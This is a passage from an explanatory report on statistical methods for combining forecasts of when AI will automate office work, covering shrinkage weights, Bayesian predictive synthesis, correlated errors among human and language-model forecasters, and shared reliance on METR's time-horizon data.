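A large survey needs neither adjustment if its respondents have all seen the same public evidence. With 1,580 respondents, *d* is almost exactly 1 even if half the variation is noise, because averaging removes that noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, finds that simple averaging of geopolitical forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. The case for extremizing AI forecasts is strongest when they come from a few careful people who have seen different companies' unpublished results.

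### Shrinking weights towards equality

Weights calculated from forecasters' past errors often do no better than equal weights, even though equal weights take no account of who has been more accurate. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, and the usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy by more than better weights could improve it.

Take two forecasters with independent errors, and suppose the official estimates how accurate each is from their past forecasts. With ρ = 0, the earlier formula gives the better forecaster a weight of σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). If the two are about equally good, that weight is close to one half, so she has little to gain, and a short record may well point to the wrong person. This table shows roughly how many past outcomes she needs before estimated weights become better than equal ones:

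| Second forecaster's typical error is larger by | Best weight on the first | Past outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 110 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 30 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 |

The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly with the number of forecasters. Someone combining forecasts from 23 forecasters whose errors may be correlated would have to estimate 23 variances and 253 correlations. The forecasters' track records are also misleading if their relative accuracy changes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) gives such changes as another cause of unstable weights.

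Shrinkage offers a compromise. If ŵᵢ is the estimated weight of forecaster *i*, she can use

wᵢ = 1/n + δ(ŵᵢ − 1/n),

where δ = 0 means equal weights and δ = 1 means the estimated ones. Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly proposed a Bayesian version in 1990 in which the data help determine the amount of shrinkage. In a related method from 1986, which *Forecast combinations* describes, Clemen and Winkler let the analyst state a prior view of the forecasters' errors and say how many past outcomes that view is worth. If it is worth 20, then five real outcomes get a fifth of the say.

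When the official shrinks toward equality, she is judging the forecasters exchangeable, and she moves away from equality only as the record shows differences between them.

Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, tested shrinkage on 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth. The simple average had a typical error of 1.50 percentage points, compared with 1.40 for the best forecaster and 1.74 for the worst. Even when chosen in hindsight, the best amount of shrinkage towards equality made all 23 weights equal, so it did no better than the simple average.

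Discarding most of the forecasters and averaging the remaining three or so reduced the error to 1.40, again with hindsight. A version that used only information available at the time did slightly better, at 1.38. But these gains were measured over 65 quarters, and tests could not rule out chance. The selected forecasters also changed over the years and sometimes included those with the worst overall records.

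Frazier, Covey and colleagues argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) that the puzzle arises because analysts usually estimate the weights inefficiently, then compare them with equal weights using tests too weak to detect a real improvement. Diebold and Shin's inconclusive tests are consistent with this explanation. The dispute matters little for AI timelines, because better estimation still requires outcomes, and no forecast of AGI's arrival has one yet.

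In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) propose a method that needs less history. They give less weight to forecasts far from the consensus, and shrink the weights towards prior weights based on track records or judgement. The method outperformed the alternatives they tried on Walmart's sales and on economic indicators. But distance from the consensus is poor evidence of error when most forecasters may share the same error. Applied to the four medians for general AI, the basic version without prior weights would give AI Impacts 93% of the weight, only because its survey is nearest the middle. Su and colleagues also warn that a forecaster who departs from the crowd may have valuable private information.

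Until some outcomes are known, equal weights are a reasonable default, but the official still has to decide whether to weight people or groups equally. Suppose she combines only the 1,580 researchers and the AI Futures Project's six authors. The six authors get 0.4% of the weight if every person counts the same, and 50% if each group does.

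## Bayesian predictive synthesis

The official has so far decided in separate steps whether to weight people or groups, which pooling rule to use, whether to correct for bias and what correlation to assume between errors. In Bayesian predictive synthesis (BPS), she makes all these choices together by writing down a single function. If she knows how past forecasts turned out, she can use those outcomes to improve the function.

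### From one event to a whole distribution

The official can hardly state how likely the forecasters were to give every possible set of forecasts for every possible arrival date, as Bayes' rule requires. Masuda and Irie (2024), in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*, trace BPS to a 1985 paper by Genest and Schervish, who worked out how far she can get by stating much less. Suppose she gives only her own probability *p* for an event and the average forecast μ that she expects to hear. Many fuller sets of beliefs share that average. If one rule is to be consistent with all of them, her probability after hearing a forecast *f* must be

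p + λ(f − μ),

where λ is a constant that she chooses.

In 1992, West and Crosse rewrote this rule in a way that makes λ easier to choose. The official asks herself how probable she would consider the event if the forecaster were certain that it will happen, and if he were certain that it won't. Suppose her answers are 55% and 5%. If he forecasts 30%, her probability becomes 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 5% = 20%, and if he forecasts 70%, it becomes 40%. If her probability was already 20%, she must have expected a forecast of 30%, so hearing it doesn't change her probability. Under Morris' rule, the same forecast lowered her probability from 20% to 10%, because that rule doesn't account for the forecast she expected.

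West and Crosse also split the range of possible outcomes into many short intervals and treated each interval as an event, which extends the rule to whole distributions. McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, use a version for several forecasters, for which Masuda and Irie later supplied a missing proof:

p(y | H) = ∫ α(y | x) ∏ hⱼ(xⱼ) dx.

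Here *y* is the outcome, such as the arrival date, and *H* is the set of forecasts the official has received. Forecaster *j*'s density is hⱼ, and xⱼ is one value drawn from it. The synthesis function α(y | x) is what she would believe about *y* if each forecaster had been certain of his value xⱼ. The integral averages this belief over all the values the forecasters consider possible. On a computer, she draws one date from each forecast, puts the dates into α, draws an arrival date from the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

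### The normal case

If the forecasts are bell curves with means mⱼ and variances sⱼ², the simplest synthesis function is a regression. Its centre is a + Σbⱼxⱼ and its variance is *v*. The combined forecast is then also a bell curve, with

mean = a + Σbⱼmⱼ and variance = v + Σbⱼ²sⱼ².

The variances add because she draws the xⱼ independently. The forecasters' weights, bⱼ, don't have to sum to one, and some can be negative. When they sum to one, *a* is a correction for bias, and when they sum to less, it also includes a share for her prior view. The last number, *v*, is the variance of the error that would remain even if every forecaster were certain, so it covers mistakes that none of their distributions allow for.

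Two of the forecasts for general AI show the effect of *v*. As before, the two forecasts are for different events, so this is only an illustration. Metaculus' median is 5.8 years from late November 2026, and the FRI experts' median is 23.6 years from then. Each forecast's published dates for 25% and 50% probability imply a standard deviation of roughly 1 on the logarithmic scale. With weights of one half each and *a* = 0, the combined median is 11.7 years.

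If the official sets *v* to zero, the combined variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is half that of either forecast. The 80% interval runs from 5 to 29 years, and the probability of arrival by the end of 2030 is 7%. If *v* is 0.5, the interval widens to between 3 and 42 years and the probability rises to 15%. A bias correction of *a* = −0.2 would shorten the median wait by 18%, to 9.6 years.

A correction like this can produce a date outside the range of the forecasts, which an average with positive weights that sum to one cannot do. McAlinn and West mention the case in which every forecaster is too high, so any such average is too high as well. For AI, it is a real possibility that every forecast date is too late, since most forecasters have recently underestimated progress.

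The forecasts don't have to concern *y* itself, either. Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, give the example of using a forecast of a company's earnings to predict its share price. In the same way, the official can use a forecast of HLMI as evidence about office work, as long as she says how the two dates are related.

### Where dependence enters

Multiplying the forecasters' densities only describes how to draw the xⱼ once their distributions are known; it doesn't assume that the forecasters are independent. Correlated errors enter through α, which determines what the draws together imply about the arrival date.

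Suppose six forecasters each give a median of 5 years until AI can do most office work, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Before hearing them, the official's own median was 20 years, with a standard deviation of 1. She thinks that the value each forecaster would settle on, if he became certain, is the truth plus an error with a standard deviation of 1, and that any two of these errors have a correlation of ρ. She also expected no bias. For *n* such forecasters, the regression gives

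b = 1/(n + 1 + (n − 1)ρ) and v = 1 − nb.

| ρ | Weight of each forecaster | Weight of all six | v | Combined median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6.1 years | 3.6–10 years |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 7.5 years | 3.7–15 years |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 9.1 years | 3.9–21 years |

She multiplies the same six densities in every row. As ρ rises, she gives the group less weight and her own prior more, and *v* grows because the six share more of their possible error.

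The theory doesn't determine α. In Masuda and Irie's proof, the official states only what she expects each forecaster to say on average, and the effect of one forecast on her probability can't depend on what the others said. The regression is more flexible, so to justify it she also has to state how she expects the forecasts to vary together, as McAlinn and West assume she does.

### Pools as special cases

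If α selects one of the drawn values at random, choosing forecaster *j*'s with a fixed probability wⱼ, the result is the linear pool. Bayesian model averaging is the same rule with the models' updated probabilities as the wⱼ. Johnson and West add the option of drawing from a baseline distribution, which the official sets herself, instead of using any forecaster's value. She already used a baseline when she assigned a 25% probability to the equation shared by the takeoff models being wrong.

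A linear pool suits forecasts based on rival theories because it selects one of the forecasters' dates, whereas the regression blends them. Blending is appropriate when the forecasts are imperfect measurements of the same thing.

The probabilities can also depend on the drawn values. A forecaster who follows the AI companies closely may be good at judging whether office automation will come within two years, but have little insight into whether it will come in 2045 or 2060, so the official can use his forecast mainly for early dates. Johnson and West suggest also lowering a forecaster's weight when his value is so far from what the others' values would lead her to expect that she considers it unreasonable, or so close that it adds nothing and may be a sign of herding.

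The first of these reasons is risky to apply to AI forecasts. In one of their examples, a forecaster can get at most 50% of the weight, and the baseline gets the rest. With their settings, he gets about 30% if his forecast is one standard deviation from what the decision maker expected, and about 8% if it is two away. An official who used this rule in November 2026 would have ignored the AI Futures Project just when METR's assessment had given it new evidence.

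Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, found another problem with these bell-shaped weights. When they estimated the weights from data, the curves often became so wide that the weights were almost constant, and the result was nearly an ordinary linear pool. They instead give each forecaster a score that depends on the drawn value and convert the scores into weights that sum to one. Almost all the weight can then shift from one forecaster to another at some point on the scale.

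This flexibility requires data. In one of their two simulations, a linear pool with fitted weights had the best log score when there were only 10 past outcomes. The new method was ahead with 100. (Each result comes from a single simulated dataset.)

### Learning from a series of outcomes

McAlinn and West developed the normal case for quantities that people forecast repeatedly, such as inflation. In their dynamic version, *a*, the bⱼ and *v* can drift from one quarter to the next. After each outcome, the update shifts *a* and the bⱼ in the direction that would have improved the last forecast. A discount factor controls how quickly old outcomes lose their influence. With a factor of 0.95 per quarter, an outcome from five years ago counts 36% as much as the latest one, and even an endless record has the total weight of only about 20 new outcomes, compared with about 100 for a factor of 0.99.

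They tested the method on US inflation, using four statistical models fitted to data from 1961 onwards as the forecasters. BPS began in 1977 with equal weights and learned from nearly 13 years of outcomes before the test, which covered the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.060 | 0.416 |
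| Bayesian model averaging | 0.062 | 0.488 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.058 | 0.428 |
| BPS, trained on one-quarter forecasts | 0.051 | 0.400 |
| BPS, trained on four-quarter forecasts | – | 0.369 |

At one quarter ahead, the linear pool's squared error was 12% higher than that of BPS. Model averaging did worse than the pool because it had put nearly all its weight on one model before the test began, and that model's forecasts deteriorated during the financial crisis. BPS reduced the same model's weight during the crisis. The margin might be smaller in real use. McAlinn and West chose their discount factors and priors partly because these gave accurate forecasts, although they report that similar values lead to the same conclusions. They also used revised inflation figures that were not available when the forecasts would have been made.

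The four-quarter results matter most for AI. At that horizon, the version of BPS trained on one-quarter forecasts still predicted the centre better than the linear pool, with a lower squared error, but its distributions were far too narrow. In a typical quarter, the pool assigned the actual outcome more than twice as much probability density as this version did. The version trained on four-quarter forecasts assigned it more than twice as much as the pool.

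Dynamic BPS can also be slow to react. In *Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, Masuda and Irie (2023) applied it to US inflation and found that it adapted too slowly to the sudden rise of 2020 to 2022. They improved its forecasts by estimating or averaging over the discount factors instead of fixing one value in advance. A sudden acceleration in AI would pose the same problem, because years of outcomes from a slower period would keep the weights from adjusting quickly.

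### Forecasters who come and go

The standard dynamic version of Bayesian predictive synthesis needs a forecast from every panel member in every round. Real panels rarely achieve this, and the usual ways of handling missing forecasts can change the combined forecast even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose one forecaster always says 10 years and another always says 20, so their equally weighted average is 15. If the second forecaster skips a round, averaging only the available forecasts gives 10.

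*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) keeps a missing forecaster in the model and infers what they would probably have said. For example, if two equally weighted forecasters said 10 and 20, and the second drops out while the first stays at 10, the inferred value for the second is still 20. The combined forecast stays at 15 but becomes less certain. If the first moves to 8, and the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 and equal variance, the inferred value falls to 18.2 and the combined forecast to 13.1. If the forecasts are uncorrelated, the inferred value stays at 20 and the combined forecast is 14.

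Johnson and colleagues tested this on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which more than 130 people have answered at some point. They used the 16 with the most complete records and scored year-ahead inflation forecasts over 57 quarters. The method's typical error was 8% smaller than the error from simply averaging the forecasts of whoever had answered. Filling gaps with a forecaster's last answer made the error 3% larger than the simple average's, and weighting people by their past accuracy made it 13% larger.

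The gain in the distributions was greater. In a typical quarter, BPS gave the actual outcome about 1.8 times as much probability density as the simple average did. But most of this gain, and so much of the evidence for BPS, came from one unusual episode, the pandemic and the inflation that followed. In the middle of the test, BPS did worse than the simple average.

### What BPS needs from AI timelines

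Inflation forecasts can be checked against a new outcome every quarter, but AI timelines don't have an outcome yet. Masuda and Irie's 2024 list of recent applications of Bayesian predictive synthesis includes inflation, GDP, oil, financial assets, property and public health, but no forecasts of AI.

BPS can handle forecasts in the form that AI surveys collect. Matano and Irie combined five revenue figures that one expert had given for each programme at two cinemas, from "astonishingly low" to "astonishingly high". They treated each figure as a separate forecast with its own bias and error. Compared with fitting a bell curve to the five figures, their best versions raised the density given to the actual revenue by about 2% at one cinema and 12% at the other. The five figures are much like the answers of survey respondents who name the years in which HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.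 Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, have also adapted BPS to combine forecasts of a single quantile, such as the 10% point. But the cinemas had 52 and 42 past programmes from which to estimate the biases and errors, and there are no outcomes for the respondents' HLMI forecasts.

The official learns only a little about the forecasters' bias by waiting. Suppose she uses the combined forecast with a median of 11.7 years and *v* = 0.5, and thinks the forecasters are equally likely to be unbiased or too early by a factor of two. The probability of arrival by the end of 2030 is 15% in the first case and 4% in the second. If general AI hasn't arrived by then, the weights on the two cases move from 50% each to 47% and 53%.

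She could instead estimate *a*, the bⱼ and *v* from proxy questions, such as forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. These resolve quickly and may show which forecasters deserve more weight, but the inflation test suggests that they would be a poor guide to *v*. Going from one quarter to four in that test made the distributions far too narrow, so she can hardly infer the width of a ten-year forecast from questions that resolve within a year.

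The remaining source is her prior. BPS then needs the same assumptions as the earlier model of correlated errors, and it can't make them any more reliable. It does require her to write them all down, including one that the other methods let her skip, which is what she expected each source to say. A defensible specification would state at least the following (the numbers are invented, apart from the sources' own dates):

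| Part of the specification | What the official writes |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Years from late November 2026 until AI can do most office work, on a log scale, if this happens before 2100 |
| Her own prior | Median of 15 years |
| Sources | AI Futures Project (TED-AI), Metaculus, AI Impacts (HLMI) and FRI's experts, each counted as one forecaster |
| Weights | 0.2 for each source and 0.2 for her prior |
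| Corrections for different events | Multiply Metaculus' wait by 0.8 because its event requires robotics, and the HLMI wait by two thirds because it covers every task |
| Expected forecasts | After these corrections, 15 years from each source |
| Error that no source covers | v = 0.5, then again with v = 1 |
| Missing sources | Infer what they would have said, and don't rescale the weights |
| Revisions | Which proxy results would change which of these numbers, decided in advance |

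The sources have medians of about 1.1, 5.8, 15.6 and 23.6 years, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the combined median is 7.2 years, or early 2034. The probability that AI can do most office work is 7% by the end of 2028 and 62% by the end of 2035. Setting *v* to 1 changes these to 13% and 59%, so the choice of *v* affects the case for having the retraining programme ready by 2028 much more than the case for 2035.

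The weights are harder to defend than *v*. If she moves the AI Futures Project's weight of 0.2 to her own prior, the two probabilities fall to 1% and 36%. The project has this much influence partly because of the log scale, on which a wait of one year is as far below 15 years as 225 years is above it.

In the row for expected forecasts, 15 years is also too high for the AI Futures Project, which is known for early dates. If the official expected 3 years instead, a forecast of about one year is much less surprising, and she has to raise *a* by 0.2 × ln(15/3) = 0.32. This moves the combined median to 9.9 years and lowers the probability for 2035 from 62% to 46%.

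## How far AI forecasters depend on one another

The official's probability of general AI by the end of 2035 was 7% when she assumed that forecasters' errors were independent, and 36% when she assumed a correlation of 0.8. She can't tell from the forecasts alone which assumption is right, but she can look at why forecasters might share errors. They might use the same data or models, borrow one another's opinions, or be influenced by friendships and incentives. The way people are chosen for or join a panel might also matter. There is some evidence of each among AI forecasters, though little of it shows how much correlation they cause.

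### One series of measurements in many forecasts

Several organisations build forecasts on METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project extrapolates them to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses them to translate its own capability scale into task lengths. At RAND, Sarma and colleagues note that if horizons keep doubling every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, AI will complete week-long tasks unaided by the late 2020s. At the faster recent rate, this would happen in late 2026 or early 2027. They also suggest that decision makers monitor time horizons as an indicator.

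In March 2026, METR corrected the series, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. To see how this affects a forecast, suppose the best system's horizon had grown from 40 minutes to 320 minutes in a year, and the correction lowers only the second figure, by the full 20%. A forecaster wants to know when AI will manage tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours.

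| | Before the correction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Latest time horizon | 320 minutes | 256 minutes |
| Doubling time | 4.0 months | 4.5 months |
| Wait until a one-month horizon | 20 months | 24 months |

The forecast moves four months later because the trend now starts lower and rises more slowly. This shift is small compared with the decades between some forecasts. But before March, every forecast that fitted a trend to the series would have been too early for the same reason, and comparing those forecasts would not have revealed the error. Nguyen and Fithian's finding about METR's shorter tasks, which suggests that early growth in horizons was easier than it looked, also affects all of these forecasts.

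METR also wrote the assessment of Anthropic that led the AI Futures Project to change its dates in November, and two METR staff members helped write the paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement. An official who counts the time horizons, the assessment and the paper as three separate sources is relying on METR for all of them.

### Borrowed models and opinions

A forecaster can use someone else's model and still report their own date. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, gives the example of someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors model and gets a median of 2030. Any error in the model's structure also affects that person's forecast. Such errors can last a long time, because single teams or individuals build most of the influential models and, according to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has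 systematically tried to reproduce their results.

People also borrow the dates themselves. The forum post raises the suspicion that everything its readers know about timelines comes from about ten people. If so, someone who hears similar dates from thirty acquaintances has learned much less than they think. A commenter recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen people expected AI to pass some threshold very soon. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, and those people had heard it from others, who had it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. (He was right, and it happened about a year later.)

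In a survey linked to the post, held in October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk, ranked the three sources they deferred to most. The most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and "myself", each given at least twice as often as any other. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The organisers then grouped sources whose views rest on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster with the biological anchors model, so three of the five people named most often were close to being one source.

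The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Anyone could answer it, and those who did probably don't represent even the forums' users. Some may have named themselves because they like to think their views are their own, and it's hard to tell being persuaded from deferring. There seems to be no newer survey of this kind, and more recent evidence comes from single cases, such as Kokotajlo's partial deference to two researchers in August 2026.

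Another commenter points out that members of a community can also distrust the same people. If Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, says that these methods can't lead to AGI, some readers may become more confident that AGI is near. A community may also ignore whole fields, such as cognitive science or the history of technology. Knowledge from those fields would then be missing from every forecast in the community.

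### Networks, incentives and selection

The people who make AI forecasts and the people who review them often know one another. Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on a report that reviews their forecasts. FutureSearch, which tracks how forecasts change, also helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*. This isn't improper, and a reviewer who never spoke to the modellers would probably make more mistakes. But the official shouldn't treat a review as an outside check on the forecasts it covers.

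Incentives can push many forecasts in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their spending and their forecasts aren't independent evidence. Prediction market traders may own shares in those companies. Companies can also influence the scores that outsiders extrapolate. For example, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Anyone who fitted a trend to that ranking would have shared the resulting error, whatever their incentives.

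Shared forecasts can also come true because people act on them. Chip companies coordinated their investment around Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Similarly, if forecasts that AI will arrive soon attract money and staff that speed up research, forecasters who copied one another could all turn out to be right.

Selection can produce a shared error among forecasters who have never met. Suppose that in a large population, people's estimates of the wait for general AI are right on average on a natural-log scale, with a standard deviation of 1. If only those in the earlier half find the subject urgent enough to join a forecasting panel, the geometric mean of the panel's estimates will be 0.45 times the true wait. If the true wait is 20 years, that mean will be about 9 years, and recruiting more people in the same way won't correct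 it. Real selection is less extreme and can also work in the other direction. For example, AI Impacts' survey underrepresents staff at the leading companies, who may have seen evidence for earlier dates.

### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They write that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". Later in the report, they warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. The agreement can still support earlier dates, but less strongly if the errors are correlated.

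The report sometimes uses "independent" loosely. As further support, it cites a European assessment it calls independent, which reviewed "the same evidence" and reached a similar conclusion. RAND also published that assessment. A second review of the same evidence can reveal mistakes in the reasoning but not in the evidence itself.

An invented example shows how much it matters whether forecasting methods are independent. Suppose each of three methods has an 80% chance of moving its forecast earlier if AI is closer than people had thought, and a 40% chance if it isn't. All three then move earlier.

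| How the methods move | Likelihood ratio | Probability that AI is closer, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Each on separate evidence | 8 | 89% |
| Equally likely to be separate or in lockstep | 2.8 | 74% |
| Always in lockstep | 2 | 67% |

Even a 50% chance that the methods move in lockstep removes most of the extra evidence from their agreement.

One objection is that forecasts can shift together without forecasters copying one another. Metaculus' median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the survey median for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. AI improved very quickly over those years. If nearly everyone had underestimated its progress, as Todd found for more recent forecasts, nearly everyone should have moved in the same direction. A forecaster who kept their old estimate to stay independent would have become less accurate.

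This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the shift as herd behaviour. The official should accept that the forecasters were probably right to move, but she should count the evidence behind the shift only once, even if several methods reflect it. Although the forecasts moved in the same direction, 2033 and 2047 are still 14 years apart.

Davidson's semi-informative priors leave out all evidence about AI's capabilities, including the evidence that other methods share, and their probability of AGI by 2036 falls with each year that AGI doesn't arrive. So the methods whose forecasts moved earlier are those that use the same visible progress. That is no reason to doubt the progress, but the methods are poorly described as independent.

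### Language models as forecasters

The official could also ask a language model for its forecast, once or a hundred times. Even if she doesn't, models may have shaped what she reads. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the first drafts of the RAND report. Sarma and colleagues checked and revised those drafts, and say they watched for blind spots that the models might share.

Averaging repeated runs of one model improves its forecasts only slightly. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If each run's error is the sum of a part shared by all the runs and an independent part, this implies that about 93% of the squared error was shared. In *CHAIN* (2026), averaging five forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 improved the score from 0.235 to 0.231, which implies about 98%.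 These shares include the randomness of the outcomes themselves, which averaging cannot remove. Even a perfect forecaster who says 70% about events that happen 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21.

Averaging made GPT-5.1's answers much more coherent, but accuracy improved far less. Its probabilities for an event and for the opposite event should sum to one, and the squared error in that sum fell by 76%, while the Brier score, which measures accuracy, fell by less than 7%. An official who judged the forecasts by their consistency would have overestimated the gain. She could make a similar mistake by treating a small spread between runs as a sign of accuracy. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) finds that GPT-5.4's forecasts for 50 events had an average standard deviation of about four percentage points over five runs. This shows how repeatable the answers are, but a model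 can give the same wrong answer every time.

Asking models from different companies helps somewhat more, but their errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

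That correlation exaggerates how alike the models' mistakes are. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the model's probability, and the outcome of each question is the same for all three models. Two people who chose probabilities independently at random, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, would have errors with a correlation of 0.96 if half the questions resolved "yes". Spiro's comparison with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters is therefore fair only if those were calculated in the same way on similar questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

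*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses benchmark questions with several possible wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, about twice the baseline rate or more. More accurate models agreed on errors more often. If forecasts behave the same way, a better model will be more useful to the official, but adding a second one will help her less.

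In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts of 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging them improved on the typical model's Brier score by less than 1%. A model that differs from the rest can improve a combination more. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but leaving it out of the best combination lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, give no confidence intervals, so they treat the sizes of these effects as only indicative. They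 also chose and scored the combinations on the same questions.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had far more data, with 70 models in 16 comparison groups. In 11 of the groups, some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, but adding more models didn't consistently help. They learned the weights for each pair from resolved questions, which the official doesn't have for AI timelines. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the models' average forecast did much worse than a human prediction market, with about twice the Brier score.

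Language models could also make human forecasters more alike. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but the shift was no longer statistically significant after he accounted for the general movement towards the true outcome. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated, so it can't rule out such an effect.

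Spiro also found that Metaculus forecasters and the models made similar errors on questions from before ChatGPT. Across five topics, their average errors had a correlation of 0.87, and on 16 technology questions both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. The resemblance disappeared on later questions, and with only five topics either result could be chance. He attributes the resemblance to the models learning human biases from human writing. If he is right, a language model's agreement with the official's panel is poor evidence that the panel is correct.

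### What the official can do about dependence

The official can keep discussion from influencing her forecasters' estimates by having them write the estimates down before they talk. This works best just after new evidence appears. When METR publishes its next assessment, she could ask her panel for new probabilities before its members read one another's reactions. They will still be influenced by the years they have already spent reading one another, and if they rely on the same faulty data, their estimates will share its errors.

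Discussion between forecasters isn't always harmful. Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters and experts in a tournament on existential risk still disagreed substantially after months of structured debate. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different language models but not in groups of copies of the same model. Giving each model different evidence also prevents herding. The organiser of a human panel could try this by having each member study different reports before the panel meets.

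Forecasters can also report two dates, one from their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. Suppose one of five forecasters expects AI to do most office work in 5 years. The other four would say 20 on their own, but they respect the first and move halfway towards her on the log scale, to 10. Averaged on that scale, their final dates give 8.7 years, while their own views give 15.2. The first forecaster's view has 60% of the weight in the final average, though it appears to have 20%, and the latest date is now twice the earliest instead of four times, without any new evidence. If the four were right to trust her, 8.7 years may still be the better forecast. The official can judge whether it is if she has both sets of dates.

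This remedy depends on people knowing where their views came from. A commenter on the forum post argues that they often don't, since they can be persuaded by a technical argument mainly because they admire the person making it. They have also heard only some of the arguments, and perhaps none of the counterarguments. The word "defer" is also ambiguous, since some people use it to mean adopting another person's probability outright and others use it to mean moving towards it.

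Another option is to average forecasts within each cluster before averaging across clusters, so that a large group of like-minded people doesn't dominate the result. This fails when clusters overlap, as they do here. Clustering by employer would put the AI Futures Project and RAND in different clusters, although both use METR's time horizons. Clustering by data would separate forecasters who share friends or a model but use different data.

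She can also replace her single value of ρ with a prior. Suppose she uses the four medians for general AI from earlier, gives 10% to ρ = 0, 30% to 0.3, 40% to 0.5 and 20% to 0.8, and again chooses σ to fit. Her probability of general AI is then about 5% by the end of 2030 and about 24% by the end of 2035. Two thirds of that 5% comes from the 20% she gave to ρ = 0.8, so her probability of an early arrival depends mostly on the weight she is least sure of. She could estimate ρ from fields where forecasts are regularly checked against outcomes. For example, *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) finds highly correlated errors among models that predicted Covid-19 cases. But correlations between forecasts of a few weeks of an epidemic may differ greatly from those between forecasts of decades of AI research.

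Discounting is a simpler method, in which a forecaster counts the first report of some evidence in full and raises the likelihood ratio of each later report to a power below one. METR's assessment, with a likelihood ratio of 6, took her from 20% to 60%. If a colleague's new confidence seems to come half from the assessment and half from something he saw himself, she can multiply her odds by 6^0.5, or about 2.4, instead of 6. This brings her to 79%, compared with 90% if she had treated his view as wholly separate. To choose the power, she has to ask him what changed his mind. Discounting only corrects for counting the evidence twice, so it doesn't fix her first step from 20% to 60% if the assessment itself is wrong.

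To guard against an error in shared evidence, she can repeat her calculation with time horizons 20% lower, without METR's data, or with one cluster removed, and compare the results in a table. She needs the forecasters' models, or at least their help, because she can't remove METR's data from a published median. A sensitivity table covers only the errors that someone thought to include. In 2020, for example, varying the weights on Cotra's anchors would not have revealed that the growth rate behind all of them was far too low.

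## Using track records to set weights and correct bias

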